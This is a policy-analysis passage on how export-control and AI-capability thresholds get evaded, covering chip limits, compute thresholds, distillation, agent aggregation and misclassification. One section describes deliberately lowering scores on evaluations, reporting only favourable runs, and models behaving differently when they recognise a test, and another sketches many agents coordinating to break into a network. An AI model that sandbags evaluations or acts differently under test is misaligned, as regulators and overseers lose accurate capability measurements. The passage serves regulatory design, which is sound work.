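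The government did not act on the H20 until April 2025, when it imposed a restriction by letter without changing the published thresholds. According to NVIDIA, the letter required a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its connection speed or a combination of the two, which made the H20's own performance the threshold. Fortune (2025) reported that the restriction also covered AMD's MI308. By then H20 sales were large, at $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended that month (NVIDIA, 2025).

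In late July the US government signalled that it might allow H20 sales again, as Fortune (2025) reported, and by December it had approved limited quantities. By then Chinese regulators had banned H20 imports, apparently to help domestic manufacturers, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025).

### Limits drawn around finished products

Nvidia designed its earlier chips for China to stay within the thresholds. In its January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security instead set the thresholds to accommodate chips that already existed. The rule names two chips that qualify for case-by-case review, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. According to AMD's published specifications, the MI325X has a total processing performance of about 20,900, less than 1% below the limit of 21,000, and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second, against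 a limit of 6,500.

These limits are much looser than the old ones. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), the H20 had been the most powerful chip Chinese companies could legally buy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts the H200's processing power at over six times the H20's. The government had decided to sell China more, and how much it should sell is a separate question from whether a manufacturer can get around the limits.

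On that narrower question, the 2026 rule is better written. It finally measures memory bandwidth, and a chip above either limit faces a presumption of denial, so a designer has to stay below both. Its definitions also leave little room for relabelling, because an exporter that doesn't count a connection to memory as part of the chip's connection speed must count it as memory bandwidth.

The rule also leaves little reason to design a chip specially for China. BIS describes the rule as covering chips that were already on sale in the United States when it came out. For each product, the total TPP an exporter sends to China can be at most half the total it has shipped to American customers. A chip that Nvidia made only for China would have no American sales, so its export limit would be zero.

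Independent testing guards against false declarations. The laboratory chooses which chips from a batch to test and must have no financial stake in the sale. Exporters must also explain any change to a model's specifications since its launch. They report some figures that aren't subject to a limit, such as connection speed, memory capacity and power consumption. If manufacturers start to improve performance through one of these instead, officials should be able to see it in the applications without waiting for a newsletter to report it.

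### When a cut-down product is a success

Officials could reasonably reply that a threshold should lead manufacturers to make cut-down products. They want manufacturers to remove dangerous capability, and they have no reason to object if the harmless version sells. If every product just below a threshold counted as evasion, no threshold could succeed.

The H20 is a fairly good example of a chip designed to stay below a threshold. Its TPP is 85% lower than the H100's, so a company training a large model would need almost seven H20s to match the peak computing power of one H100. Training usually runs short of computing power before memory bandwidth. Most of BIS's case for the 2023 rule concerned chips that could train advanced models, and the rule greatly reduced the computing power available for that purpose.

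What decides the matter is how well the redesigned product performs the task that the rule is meant to prevent:

share kept = performance of the redesigned product on the dangerous task / performance of the original

If the share is close to 1, the manufacturer has evaded the rule. If it is so low that the product no longer serves the dangerous purpose, or does so only at a prohibitive cost, the threshold has worked. Performance on the rule's own parameter can't distinguish these cases, because every redesigned product is made to score lower on it.

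| Redesign | Cut in what the rule measured | Share kept for training | Share kept for inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 to A800 | 33% of connection speed | Close to 1 | Close to 1 |
| H100 to H20 | 85% of TPP | About 0.15 per chip | About 1.2 with few users |

The A800 was clearly evasion, but the H20 was evasion only if officials also wanted to limit inference. In 2023 they had said much more about training. Inference became more important afterwards, as developers got better results by letting models work longer on each problem. Agents also depend on inference, since an agent may produce thousands of tokens during one task.

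ChinaTalk treats the H20 as a gap in the controls for this reason. In *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, Leicht sets out the case for selling China inference capacity, while granting that most reasonable observers seem to oppose it. ChinaTalk and Leicht disagree about which capability is dangerous, and measuring the chip cannot settle that. If a regulator writes a rule's purpose into its text, it is at least possible to tell later whether a product evaded that purpose.

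The same test can help a regulator choose a parameter. If developers can get below the threshold while giving up little dangerous capability, the parameter is a poor one, however objective or convenient it may be. A regulator could estimate how much they would give up by asking engineers to design the most dangerous product they can that stays below a proposed threshold. SemiAnalysis tried something like this on paper in 2023 and got the wrong answer, so the engineers should probably build the product and test it, which is expensive for chips but often cheap for agents.

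### Staying below a compute threshold

Training compute has a low cost of evasion. Suppose a developer plans a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and stops at 9.9 × 10²⁴ to stay below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. It gives up about 18% of the compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, developers make up that loss in

log(1.2 / 0.99) / log 3 ≈ 0.18 years

or about two months. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, at 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is just below the threshold. There is no public evidence that Alibaba chose the figure for that reason, and the figure alone couldn't reveal it.

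A developer can also shift training to a stage whose compute the rule doesn't include. Developers first train a model on a large body of text and then train it further on selected tasks. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5, because it put more effort into the later stage. OpenAI had good technical reasons for this, and nothing suggests that it was avoiding a rule. But the case shows that a company can release a better model while using less training compute in total.

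Another method is to train a small model on the answers of a large one. In January 2025 DeepSeek used its R1 model to produce about 800,000 training examples and trained several smaller models on them. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a mathematics contest. The same base model scored 47% when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead of on R1's examples.

The extra training was tiny. If each example was 10,000 tokens long, a single pass took

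6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (8 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

which is about one 6,500th of the EU threshold. Much of the small model's skill came from the compute that went into R1, and a count of the small model's own training leaves this out.

Lawmakers can close some of these gaps by counting more of the compute that goes into a model. The preamble to the EU AI Act counts compute used for later training and for producing synthetic training data, as long as this happens before deployment. The count can't include the compute customers use to run the model, because nobody knows that amount in advance. Letting an agent run longer is therefore probably the easiest way around a compute threshold, and a developer may do this without thinking about the threshold.

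### Scoring low on a known test

Developers have mostly gamed tests to score higher. In April 2025 Meta advertised second place for its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The version on the site was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation, which differed from the version people could download. When LMArena ranked the downloadable version, it came 32nd. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer. BIS addresses much the same problem by requiring exporters to explain any change in a chip's specifications.

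*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study that came out later that month, found that Meta had also tested 27 private variants on LMArena before the launch. A developer who can test privately and publish one result gains from luck alone. If 27 variants are equally good and their scores vary only by chance, the best score will on average be about two standard deviations too high.

A tier with heavy duties reverses the incentive, because a developer who wants to avoid the duties needs a low score. The same methods can lower a score, and lowering it is easier than raising it. A developer can train the model to fail tasks that resemble the test while leaving it as capable as before on everything else, whereas raising the score on a test the model hasn't memorised requires making the model better at something.

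Selective reporting is even simpler. Suppose an agent succeeds in 60% of attempts at breaking into a test network, and a rule puts it in the higher tier if it succeeds in at least 6 of 12 runs. The agent misses the mark by chance about 16% of the time. A developer who can repeat the whole test five times and submit the lowest result will have at least one miss with probability

1 − 0.84⁵ ≈ 58%

A developer could stay below a threshold by reporting only its favorable test results, even though every figure it submits is genuine. A regulator can prevent this by requiring developers to register each test before running it and report every result, or by having someone else do the testing. BIS's rule that the laboratory picks the chips is a simple version of the second option.

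A developer can also choose weak test conditions. The agent in the earlier example went from a four-hour time horizon to a sixteen-hour one when given a larger running budget. A developer could ship it with the small budget as its default, which would put it below an eight-hour threshold, and customers could restore the longer horizon by changing a setting. In 2022, BIS counted the speed that a chip was "programmable to have", and a rule for agents could likewise count the budget, tools and permissions that a customer can switch on.

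Models themselves may behave differently when they recognise a test, which can distort a result even if the developer is honest.

Companies have a commercial reason to avoid low scores, because a company that wants to sell a coding agent has to say that it codes well. BIS already makes use of this incentive when it takes the highest performance figure a manufacturer claims in a brochure. A regulator could similarly hold developers to the best result they publish anywhere, so that a company couldn't advertise one level of skill and declare a lower one. This would work for general skills such as coding, but it would do little for skills that nobody advertises, such as help with biological weapons.

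Documented cases of developers deliberately lowering their models' scores to avoid a rule are hard to find, perhaps because few duties have depended on scores until now. The AI Security Institute found that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, but the cheating was aimed at passing. Nvidia designed a slower version of its A100 chip only after export restrictions gave it a reason to, and did so within a few months.

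### Ranking the parameters by the cost of evasion

The six candidate parameters for agents differ greatly in how much real capability a developer must give up to lower them. The order below, from easiest to hardest to evade, is a judgement and assumes that the developer knows the rule.

| Parameter | Cheapest way to a lower value | Capability given up |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Train the model to fail the published tasks, or report the worst run | Almost none |
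| Training compute | Use a larger model's answers, or rely on longer running time | Little |
| Time horizon | Test with a small budget or poor tools | Little, unless the tester sets the conditions |
| Affordances | Remove a tool or permission | A lot for that installation, none if the user can restore it |
| Help to a human attacker | Make the model refuse dangerous requests | A lot for a hosted service, little for an open-weight model |
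| Completion of a realistic task | Make the agent unable to do the task | Nearly all, if the test is unseen and outsiders run it |

Affordances are in the middle because their place depends on who might do harm. If an office removes the administrator's password from its agent, the agent can't use that password to delete records by mistake. The office has reached a lower tier by becoming safer, which is the result the rule should encourage. But an attacker who controls the agent can give it another password, so the change does very little to prevent deliberate misuse.

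Refusals can similarly keep a model's result below a threshold. A hosted model that reliably refuses to help with a weapon gives an attacker less help, and a low trial result reflects that. Users can remove the refusals from an open-weight model, so testers should remove them before the trial.

Realistic tasks come last in the table because the test is close to the harm itself. If a determined tester can't get an agent to break into an unfamiliar, well-defended network under any conditions they try, the agent is probably not much use to someone who wants to break into one. This holds only while the test stays secret. Once developers know the network, they can train an agent to fail on it as easily as on a public benchmark, and the parameter moves to the top of the table. A test such as Zero Energy would need to change between uses.

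Measures that are harder to evade are generally less convenient to use. Benchmark scores and training compute are easy to obtain and easy to evade, while a realistic test takes months to build. If a regulator saves money by testing only agents whose models exceed a compute threshold, it joins the two conditions with "and", as BIS did in 2022. A developer could then avoid the test by staying below the compute threshold, so the rule would be only as hard to evade as training compute is. The regulator can make evasion harder and keep most of the savings by also testing some agents below the threshold, chosen at random or because their published results look too good for their size.

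## Many small units used together

A buyer can also get around a threshold by combining products that fall below it. If only computers above a certain performance need a licence, the buyer can order twenty slower ones and connect them into a system that exceeds the limit. This is called the aggregation problem. Officials can't detect it by watching for suspicious new products, because the manufacturer changes nothing and may not know what the buyer is planning.

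### Clusters of ordinary computers

In August 2000, the US government raised the licence threshold for computers bound for countries such as Russia and China to 28,000 MTOPS. People had already networked ordinary computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, a figure that a Commerce Department advisory committee had reported in May 1999. In a December 2000 audit, GAO concluded that controls on individual machines were ineffective because nobody needed a licence for the parts of a cluster.

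The government expected computers with four new processors and a rating of about 24,000 MTOPS to go on sale within months. Three of these computers would have a combined rating of about 72,000 MTOPS. Real clusters perform below their combined rating because the machines spend time handing out tasks and exchanging results. But linking computers added only 10 to 30% to their cost, according to an analysis by Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. The software was widely available, and universities around the world taught the programming. One Indian facility on the US list of risky buyers openly advertised its own cluster design.

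Commerce's advisers had examined three replacements for MTOPS:

- **Counting processors** was simple and would not need updating as processors improved, but experts couldn't agree on what counts as one processor.
- **Power dissipation**, a ratio of watts per MTOPS to the size of the box, could give two equally fast computers different scores because of their cases.
- **A common benchmark** gave results that changed with the operating system, and some in the industry expected designers to find ways around it.

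All three describe a single machine, so none would have covered a cluster of small ones. GAO also collected nine other ideas, two of which dealt with clusters. One was to raise the threshold to the level that clusters had reached, which would have removed the inconsistency by giving up control of many more machines. The other was to control the switches and interface cards that link computers, but these were already cheap and sold worldwide.

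### The dispute over clusters

Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build. Without a vendor's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of separate problems and move data between machines, disks and archives by hand. The Livermore analysis found that commercial clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best stand-alone parallel computers. GAO reported in 2002 that a Defense Department study from October 2001 had concluded that clusters did not match the overall performance of stand-alone American machines, and that their existence did not justify decontrolling every class of computer.

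The State Department disagreed, saying that clusters could do the same work in the vast majority of applications and that some of the countries subject to the controls might be among the best at building them. Even the Defense Department was divided. Two of its offices believed that countries of concern could build clusters above 190,000 MTOPS, while its intelligence and technology security agencies still saw significant obstacles.

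Much of this disagreement depends on the task. A cluster works well on problems that split into pieces its machines can work on separately. It does badly when each step needs the result of the one before, or when a commander needs the answer at once. GAO noted that controls on single machines could still be effective for military applications that can't be split this way.

GAO credits the audit with prompting a panel that agreed in 2004 on Adjusted Peak Performance, the formula that replaced MTOPS. GAO also asked the Defense Department to work out how to counter the military gains that other countries made from computers, including unlicensed ones, but the department took no action.

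### Density limits for chips

In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a density test for AI chips (TPP per square millimetre) to address the same problem. CSET thinks officials wanted to lower the TPP threshold from 4,800 to 1,600 to cover weaker chips bought in large numbers. On its own, the lower threshold would also have covered old data-centre chips and gaming chips, so BIS combined it with the density test.

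An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. With the 4,800 threshold alone, a buyer could match its peak computing power with four chips just below the threshold. With the density test, dense modern chips have to stay below 1,600, so the buyer needs ten. The alternative is to use larger, less dense chips, for which

total TPP = density × total area of silicon

The H100's density is about 19, so chips just below the density limit of 5.92 need more than three times as much silicon for the same total performance. They also tend to use more electricity. A density limit therefore makes combining many chips more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

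BIS also adds up all the chips on a circuit board, so ten small chips on one board count as one large chip. It doesn't add up separate boards, although a data centre consists of thousands of them.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Agents are easier to aggregate than computers because an operator can add an agent by starting another copy. The largest published example is from September 2026, when OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group had roughly 10,000 agents running at once and found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. They sent each other 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens.

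That is about 13 million tokens per agent, or 41 per second. A single agent working at the same pace would have needed

10,000 × 88 hours = 880,000 hours ≈ 100 years

Producing a result in four days is a different capability from producing it in a century, as with breaking an encryption key. What a system can do therefore depends on how many agents it runs and for how long, and a test of one agent for a few hours would not measure the effect of either.

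These agents were not weak individually, however, because their model was significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI staff also moved agents over from other problems and used a coding agent to pass the best ideas from one group to the next. OpenAI did not publish a comparison with a smaller group on the same problem. The nearest comparison is with a related, easier problem about the Euler equations, which nearly 100 agents solved in about 50 hours. That is about 5,000 agent-hours, less than a hundredth of the Navier–Stokes effort, and the Navier–Stokes agents were given the Euler result to start from.

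OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Software developer Simon Willison priced the tokens from all the problems OpenAI attempted at the public rate for GPT-6 Astra, which works out to $50 per million tokens. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost about $6.5 million. But a thousand agents working at the same pace for four hours would cost about $30,000, which many criminal groups could afford.

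### When a team matches a stronger agent

Whether a task can be divided matters for agents too. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using the same tools, instructions and computing budget. On financial analysis, which splits into separate pieces, a team with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. On a planning game in which each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39 to 70% worse than a single agent. Adding agents also tended to worsen results when a single agent already succeeded on more than 45% of tasks.

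A team of agents can do better than a single agent on a long task, even if the task doesn't divide neatly. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models the trade-off. A single agent makes more mistakes as the text it has to keep track of grows, while a team loses something each time one agent hands work to another. Splitting the task is better beyond a certain length, but only if the loss from tracking more text grows larger than the loss from a handoff.

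Much of the apparent benefit of teamwork comes from extra computing. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and teams the same number of thinking tokens for questions that require combining several facts, and the single agents did as well or better. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat one answer from one agent. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single agent could answer several times. In one of these studies, taking a majority vote of five answers raised accuracy from 67.0% to 74.7%, while a debate among five agents raised it only to 71.5%.

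These results are less reassuring for a regulator than they may sound, because researchers keep total computing equal to test whether teamwork itself helps. An attacker has no reason to do so, and a vote among five answers still beats a single answer. The results do suggest that total computing matters more than how many agents share it.

Extra attempts help only if someone can tell which one succeeded. *An Exact Generate* (2026) describes teams of small models that grew from 3 members to 30. The share of hard science questions that at least one member answered correctly rose by 13.7 points, but the team's score didn't rise because the team couldn't pick out the right answers. A computer can pick them out when it can check each result. *WybeCoder* (2026) tested agents that write programs with machine-checked proofs. For a team, allowing more model calls was worthwhile up to about 1,200. For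 an agent working step by step, the limit was about 22, after which starting a fresh copy was better. Hacking is also easy to check, since an attacker can see whether a stolen password opens an account, so using many small units together probably works better for cyberattacks than for most office work.

Shared weaknesses limit what numbers can achieve. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that if a system selects one of its members' answers, then

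accuracy ≤ 1 − β

where β is the share of questions that every member gets wrong. Chen tested 67 models on mathematics problems, and all of them failed on 17 of 330. That is over twice as many as the overlap between pairs of models would predict. Models from the same company also shared more errors than models from different companies, so copies of one model presumably share even more. This ceiling doesn't apply to agents that build on each other's partial results, as OpenAI's did.

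A commercial product comes closest to using aggregation to get around a capability threshold. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes a coordinator that assigns work to a team of publicly available models. The system solved 73.7% of the tasks on a coding benchmark, while the best single model in the team solved 69.2%. Sakana AI also reports that the system performs about as well as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos Preview, which were not publicly available and not in the team. The company advertises this as frontier capability "without the risk of export controls". The Decoder (2026) reports the objection that the product still depends on other companies' models.

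A rule restricting only Mythos-level models would have missed this combination, though the models in it were already among the strongest public ones. The evidence is less favourable for much weaker models. *Slm-mux* (2025) found that some discussion methods make small models perform worse, even though the same methods help large ones.

### The unit to be tiered

Suppose an operator runs 1,000 copies of a cheap open-weight model to break into a company's network. A coordinator gives each copy a different method to try and collects the results. Each copy has a 0.3% chance of success, and the higher tier starts at 50%. If the attempts are independent and the defender doesn't notice, the chance that at least one succeeds is

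1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If all the copies fail on the same 40% of networks because they share blind spots, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 60%, which still exceeds the threshold. These agents' tier depends on what the regulator counts as one unit.

| Unit | What the assessor examines | Tier | How the operator could avoid a higher tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | One copy of the model | Lower | No need |
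| Agent | Each agent with its own tools | Lower | No need |
| Deployment | All agents working towards one goal, with their coordinator | Higher | Divide them into groups that look separate |
| Operator | Everything one person or company runs | Higher | Use several companies or accounts |

A developer can test a model before release but can't know how many copies users will run. It could test a large team of copies, much like GAO's idea of rating computers as if fully upgraded. Critics of that idea noted that buyers could still link computers after delivery, and users can likewise build a larger team than the developer tested.

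Testing each agent separately doesn't help either, because the coordinator only sends messages and may look the most harmless of all. A regulator could count everything the coordinator directs as part of the coordinator, as BIS does with the chips on a board, but it would then be assessing the whole deployment rather than a single agent.

The deployment is the best fit because it is what attacks the network. Its boundary should depend on shared goals and information, whatever software or contracts the operator uses, because ten groups of 100 agents that exchange findings once a day are still working together. Since the number of agents can change within minutes, the operator could declare a maximum size, and the assessor could test the deployment at that size.

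Counting everything an operator runs would catch groups of agents that only look separate. It would also put a bank in the higher tier for running a thousand unconnected agents that each answer one customer's questions, and it would move towards regulating companies instead of models. A regulator could assign tiers to deployments and use operator totals only to find deployments that someone has split up.

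### Limits on totals

A limit on how many copies of an agent can run at once would need no capability test. A limit of 500 would catch the thousand agents, but the operator could run 500 for twice as long and get the same number of attempts. Copies are also hard to count, because one program can switch between many tasks. Commerce's advisers had the same difficulty counting processors.

A limit on total computing over a week or month covers both numbers and running time. If the thousand agents use a model with 30 billion parameters and work at the pace of OpenAI's agents for 88 hours, they produce about 13 billion tokens. At two operations per parameter for each token, this takes

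2 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (1.3 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP

This is about one 13,000th of the EU's threshold for training compute, so a limit on running agents would have to be much lower. A company translating a large archive might also exceed that limit, so a total is more useful for deciding which deployments to examine than for assigning their tier.

Where the agents run determines who could measure the total. A developer that hosts a model already counts each account's tokens for billing, but it can't see what the same customer buys from its competitors. A data-centre owner knows how many chips a customer rents, but usually not what the chips are doing. At peak speed, three H100s could do the arithmetic for all thousand agents, and even several times that number would hardly stand out in a large data centre. By contrast, the Bureau of Industry and Security's abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, which was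 meant to control "large clusters" of chips, would initially have allowed an approved company the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s in a single country. If the agents run on the operator's own chips, only the operator knows the total, so a regulator would have to rely on the operator's records.

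## Items the threshold puts on the wrong side

A tier rule will produce some false positives (agents of little concern in the higher tier) and false negatives (agents of real concern outside that tier) even if no developer tries to evade it. The false positive rate is the share of harmless agents that the rule flags, and the false negative rate is the share of dangerous agents that it misses.

A test with low error rates can still fill a tier with harmless agents. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 agents, of which 20 are of real concern. If the test catches 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it puts 67 agents in the tier, and 49 of them are harmless.

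| | Of real concern | Of little concern | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the higher tier | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Outside it | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flagged agents, or 27%, belong in the tier. Harmless agents outnumber dangerous ones 49 to 1, so even a small share of them is a larger number. In general,

share of flagged agents that are of real concern = d × s / (d × s + (1 − d) × f)

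where d is the share of all agents that are of real concern, s is the share of these that the test catches, and f is the false positive rate. If 200 of the 1,000 agents were of real concern, the same test would produce a tier in which 82% of the agents belonged.

Whether 27% is acceptable depends on what the tier requires. If the duties cost $10,000 per agent, the regulator imposes about $37,000 of costs for each dangerous agent it reaches. At $1 million per agent in lost sales, the figure is $3.7 million, and 49 operators have a legitimate complaint.

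A stricter pass mark reduces false positives but misses more dangerous agents. If it caught 70% of the dangerous agents and flagged 1% of the others, the tier would hold 14 dangerous agents and about 10 harmless ones, and miss six dangerous ones. The regulator could instead give the 67 flagged agents a second test with the original error rates. If its errors were independent of the first test's, about 16 dangerous agents and two or three harmless ones would remain. But, as with the chip rule of 2022, a developer could then keep an agent out of the tier by making it fail only one test, whichever was easier to fail.

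### A computer formula that counted the wrong arithmetic

Some misclassification comes from measuring the wrong thing. Until 2006 the United States rated computers by Composite Theoretical Performance, measured in MTOPS. The formula counted nearly every kind of operation a processor could perform, including arithmetic on whole numbers, arithmetic on floating-point numbers (which scientists use for quantities of very different sizes) and simple logic. It then multiplied the rate by an adjustment for the length of the numbers:

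L = 1/3 + word length / 96

A 64-bit operation counted in full and a 16-bit operation as half. The exporter used whichever length gave the highest score, then added up the processors' scores, giving less weight to all but the fastest.

During the 1990s, makers of ordinary processors added multimedia instructions, which speed up image and sound processing by handling several short numbers at once. A simplified example is a processor that can perform either one 64-bit operation or four 16-bit operations per step. The formula counts a 16-bit operation as half a 64-bit one, so four of them score 4 × ½ = 2, compared with 1 for the single 64-bit operation. The processor's rating doubles, although it is no better at simulating a weapon. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the formula overstated the scientific computing ability of such systems by up to a factor of two.

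The formula also arguably underrated vector computers, expensive machines whose processors apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers. These machines mattered most for national security. According to the bureau's manual for exporters, *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), experts agreed that the old ratings no longer ranked computers correctly.

The replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), counts only additions and multiplications of floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more. Its unit is the weighted teraflop (WT):

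APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is a processor's peak rate in trillions of operations per second, and W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. A computer needed a licence for countries such as China if its APP exceeded 0.75 WT. Two machines that each perform one trillion operations per second therefore fall on opposite sides:

- **Vector machine:** 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 WT, above the threshold.
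- **Ordinary machine:** 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 WT, below it.

An ordinary machine crosses the threshold at 2.5 teraflops and a vector machine at 0.83. By the manual's figures, a Cray X1E vector computer exceeds it with 47 processors, while a Cray XT3, which uses mass-produced AMD Opteron chips, needs 481.

The weights reflect the average share of peak speed that each kind of machine achieved on real work, and the bureau called 0.3 "a rough approximation". An average is still wrong for some machines. If an ordinary computer reaches 60% of its peak on a particular weapons calculation, its score is half its actual speed. According to the manual, software tuning can double an application's speed, but the bureau wanted a formula that exporters could apply without running tests.

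The new formula also left a large false negative in place. The manual scores a Cray XT3 with 1,024 Opteron processors at 1.6 WT. If 1,024 equally fast processors are spread over 256 ordinary servers linked by Ethernet, only the fastest server counts, and the score is 0.006 WT. The slower network does reduce the cluster's performance, but hardly by a factor of 256. The bureau accepted this discrepancy because Chinese organisations were already building such clusters.

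A computer that can't do 64-bit floating-point arithmetic has an Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) of zero. That was sensible for weapons simulation in 2006 but would be a serious mistake for AI, because developers train and run models largely with 16-bit and 8-bit numbers. A chip built only for such arithmetic could be the fastest AI chip in the world and still have an APP of zero. Total Processing Performance (TPP) now has to count the operations on short numbers that inflated the old ratings.

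### Software defined by what it does

Some control list entries describe a function instead of setting a numerical threshold. During the Arab Spring, it emerged that repressive governments were spying on dissidents with surveillance software from Western companies. Britain and France then persuaded the other Wassenaar members to add "intrusion software" to the common list in December 2013 (Hinck, 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*).

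The definition covers software that someone has specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective measures. The software must also do at least one of two things:

- extract data from the device, or change data on it;
- modify the "standard execution path" of a program so that it runs instructions from outside.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's members controlled products for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement’s Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items Put Security…*, interpreted this structure as an attempt to let researchers exchange samples of malicious code freely. They argued that the attempt failed because researchers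 now find flaws with automated tools, which the members had decided to control.

Bratus and colleagues gave two examples of defensive products they thought fitted the definition. Detours, a Microsoft software library, intercepts and redirects program execution, and engineers use it to monitor software and repair security flaws. BlackIce, the first personal firewall for Windows, installed itself by modifying the operating system's execution path. It is debatable whether Detours meets the first condition, since its main purpose isn't to hide or to defeat protection, but an exporter who risks a penalty has to take seriously the possibility that it does.

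The campaign group Privacy International reports in *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* that some of the officials who drafted the entry told it they had never intended to catch legitimate security research tools.

The United States nevertheless proposed a broad version in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada. The bureau said the entry covered penetration testing products, which companies use to look for weaknesses in their own networks. It said the controlled technology also included proprietary research on software flaws. It planned to deny licences by default for products that supported attacks on previously unknown flaws. The bureau asked companies whether the rule would harm their ability to protect networks, and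 admitted that it did not know what the effects would be.

Security companies including Symantec and FireEye objected, according to Hinck, and the Commerce Department withdrew the proposal. These companies had a commercial interest in the outcome, but human rights and internet freedom groups also opposed the proposal, even though the controls were meant to protect the people those groups served.

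*The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy* (Bratus, 2015) argues that the problem was more fundamental than careless wording. The definition was meant to describe a capability without reference to intent, but a program's "standard" behaviour is whatever its developers intended. Nobody can reliably determine that intent from the code, and developers sometimes decide only decades later that a forgotten feature is a flaw. A security patch also makes a program follow instructions it didn't originally contain. In his view, the definition therefore covers software that makes a program do something its programmers didn't intend, which includes most repairs as well as most attacks.

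Bratus and colleagues proposed controlling "exfiltration software" instead, roughly, software that sends out data it did not create and lacks informed permission to do so from the data's creator or the device's user. This definition is closer to the harm, since surveillance requires someone to receive the data. It would exempt Detours and BlackIce unless they sent data out. But an assessor would have to decide what counts as informed permission, so human intentions would still matter.

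In December 2016 the United States failed to persuade the other members to narrow the entry. A year later the members agreed to replace the wording about operating or communicating with intrusion software with "command and control", and added exemptions for activities such as reporting software flaws. Hinck found it unclear whether the changes helped security products outside those activities. In October 2021 the United States adopted the controls, with a new licence exception that allows exports to most destinations (Federal Register, 2021). The dispute over false positives had delayed the American controls for nearly eight years, although many of the same products already fell under encryption rules.

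Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) found many unresolved ambiguities in attempts to define cyber weapons. A tier for "agents that can break into computer networks" would avoid some of these, because a tester can observe whether an agent gets in. But the tier would also include every capable agent that companies use to test their own defences, since attackers and defenders need much the same skill.

### Drones under missile limits

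A clear, measurable threshold can also start catching the wrong items when the technology changes. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a 1980s arrangement among governments to limit the spread of missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. Its strictest class, Category I, includes unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. Members are supposed to refuse these exports except in rare cases, under a "strong presumption of denial".

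Large military drones such as the Predator, the Reaper and the Global Hawk fall under these rules. New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* argues that many such aircraft meet the definition without posing the nuclear threat that the regime was meant to address. But the drafters included drones deliberately, naming reconnaissance drones in the definition alongside ballistic and cruise missiles. Drones later gained more uses, and more countries wanted to buy them.

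In July 2020 the United States decided to treat Category I drones with a top speed below 800 km/h as Category II, which has no presumption of denial. The White House said the standards were over thirty years old and that two years of talks with other members had produced no agreement. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* names the Predator, the Reaper and the Global Hawk as affected drones.

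The speed test adds a third parameter to payload and range. A drone that carries 600 kg for 1,000 km at up to 500 km/h could now move to the lighter category, but a cruise missile with the same payload and range that flew at 900 km/h could not. Speed only roughly distinguishes aircraft from missiles, because a slow drone can also deliver a warhead. The government kept some discretion by applying the policy only to "a carefully selected subset".

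The Biden administration kept the policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*, the State Department said in September 2025 that it would review drone exports case by case, much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. This removes an oddity in how drones were treated. A fighter jet can carry far more than 500 kg, but the regime doesn't cover it because it has a pilot.

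These drones were less clearly false positives. In 2020 the White House also complained that the rules hurt American industry and favoured countries outside the regime. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that the State Department said in 2025 it wanted to advance American "competitiveness abroad". A government that wants to sell more drones has a reason to call them harmless. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* goes further and supports the targeted spread of more lethal American missiles as well as drones. That would change the purpose of the controls, since on this view even a correctly classified missile can be a good export.

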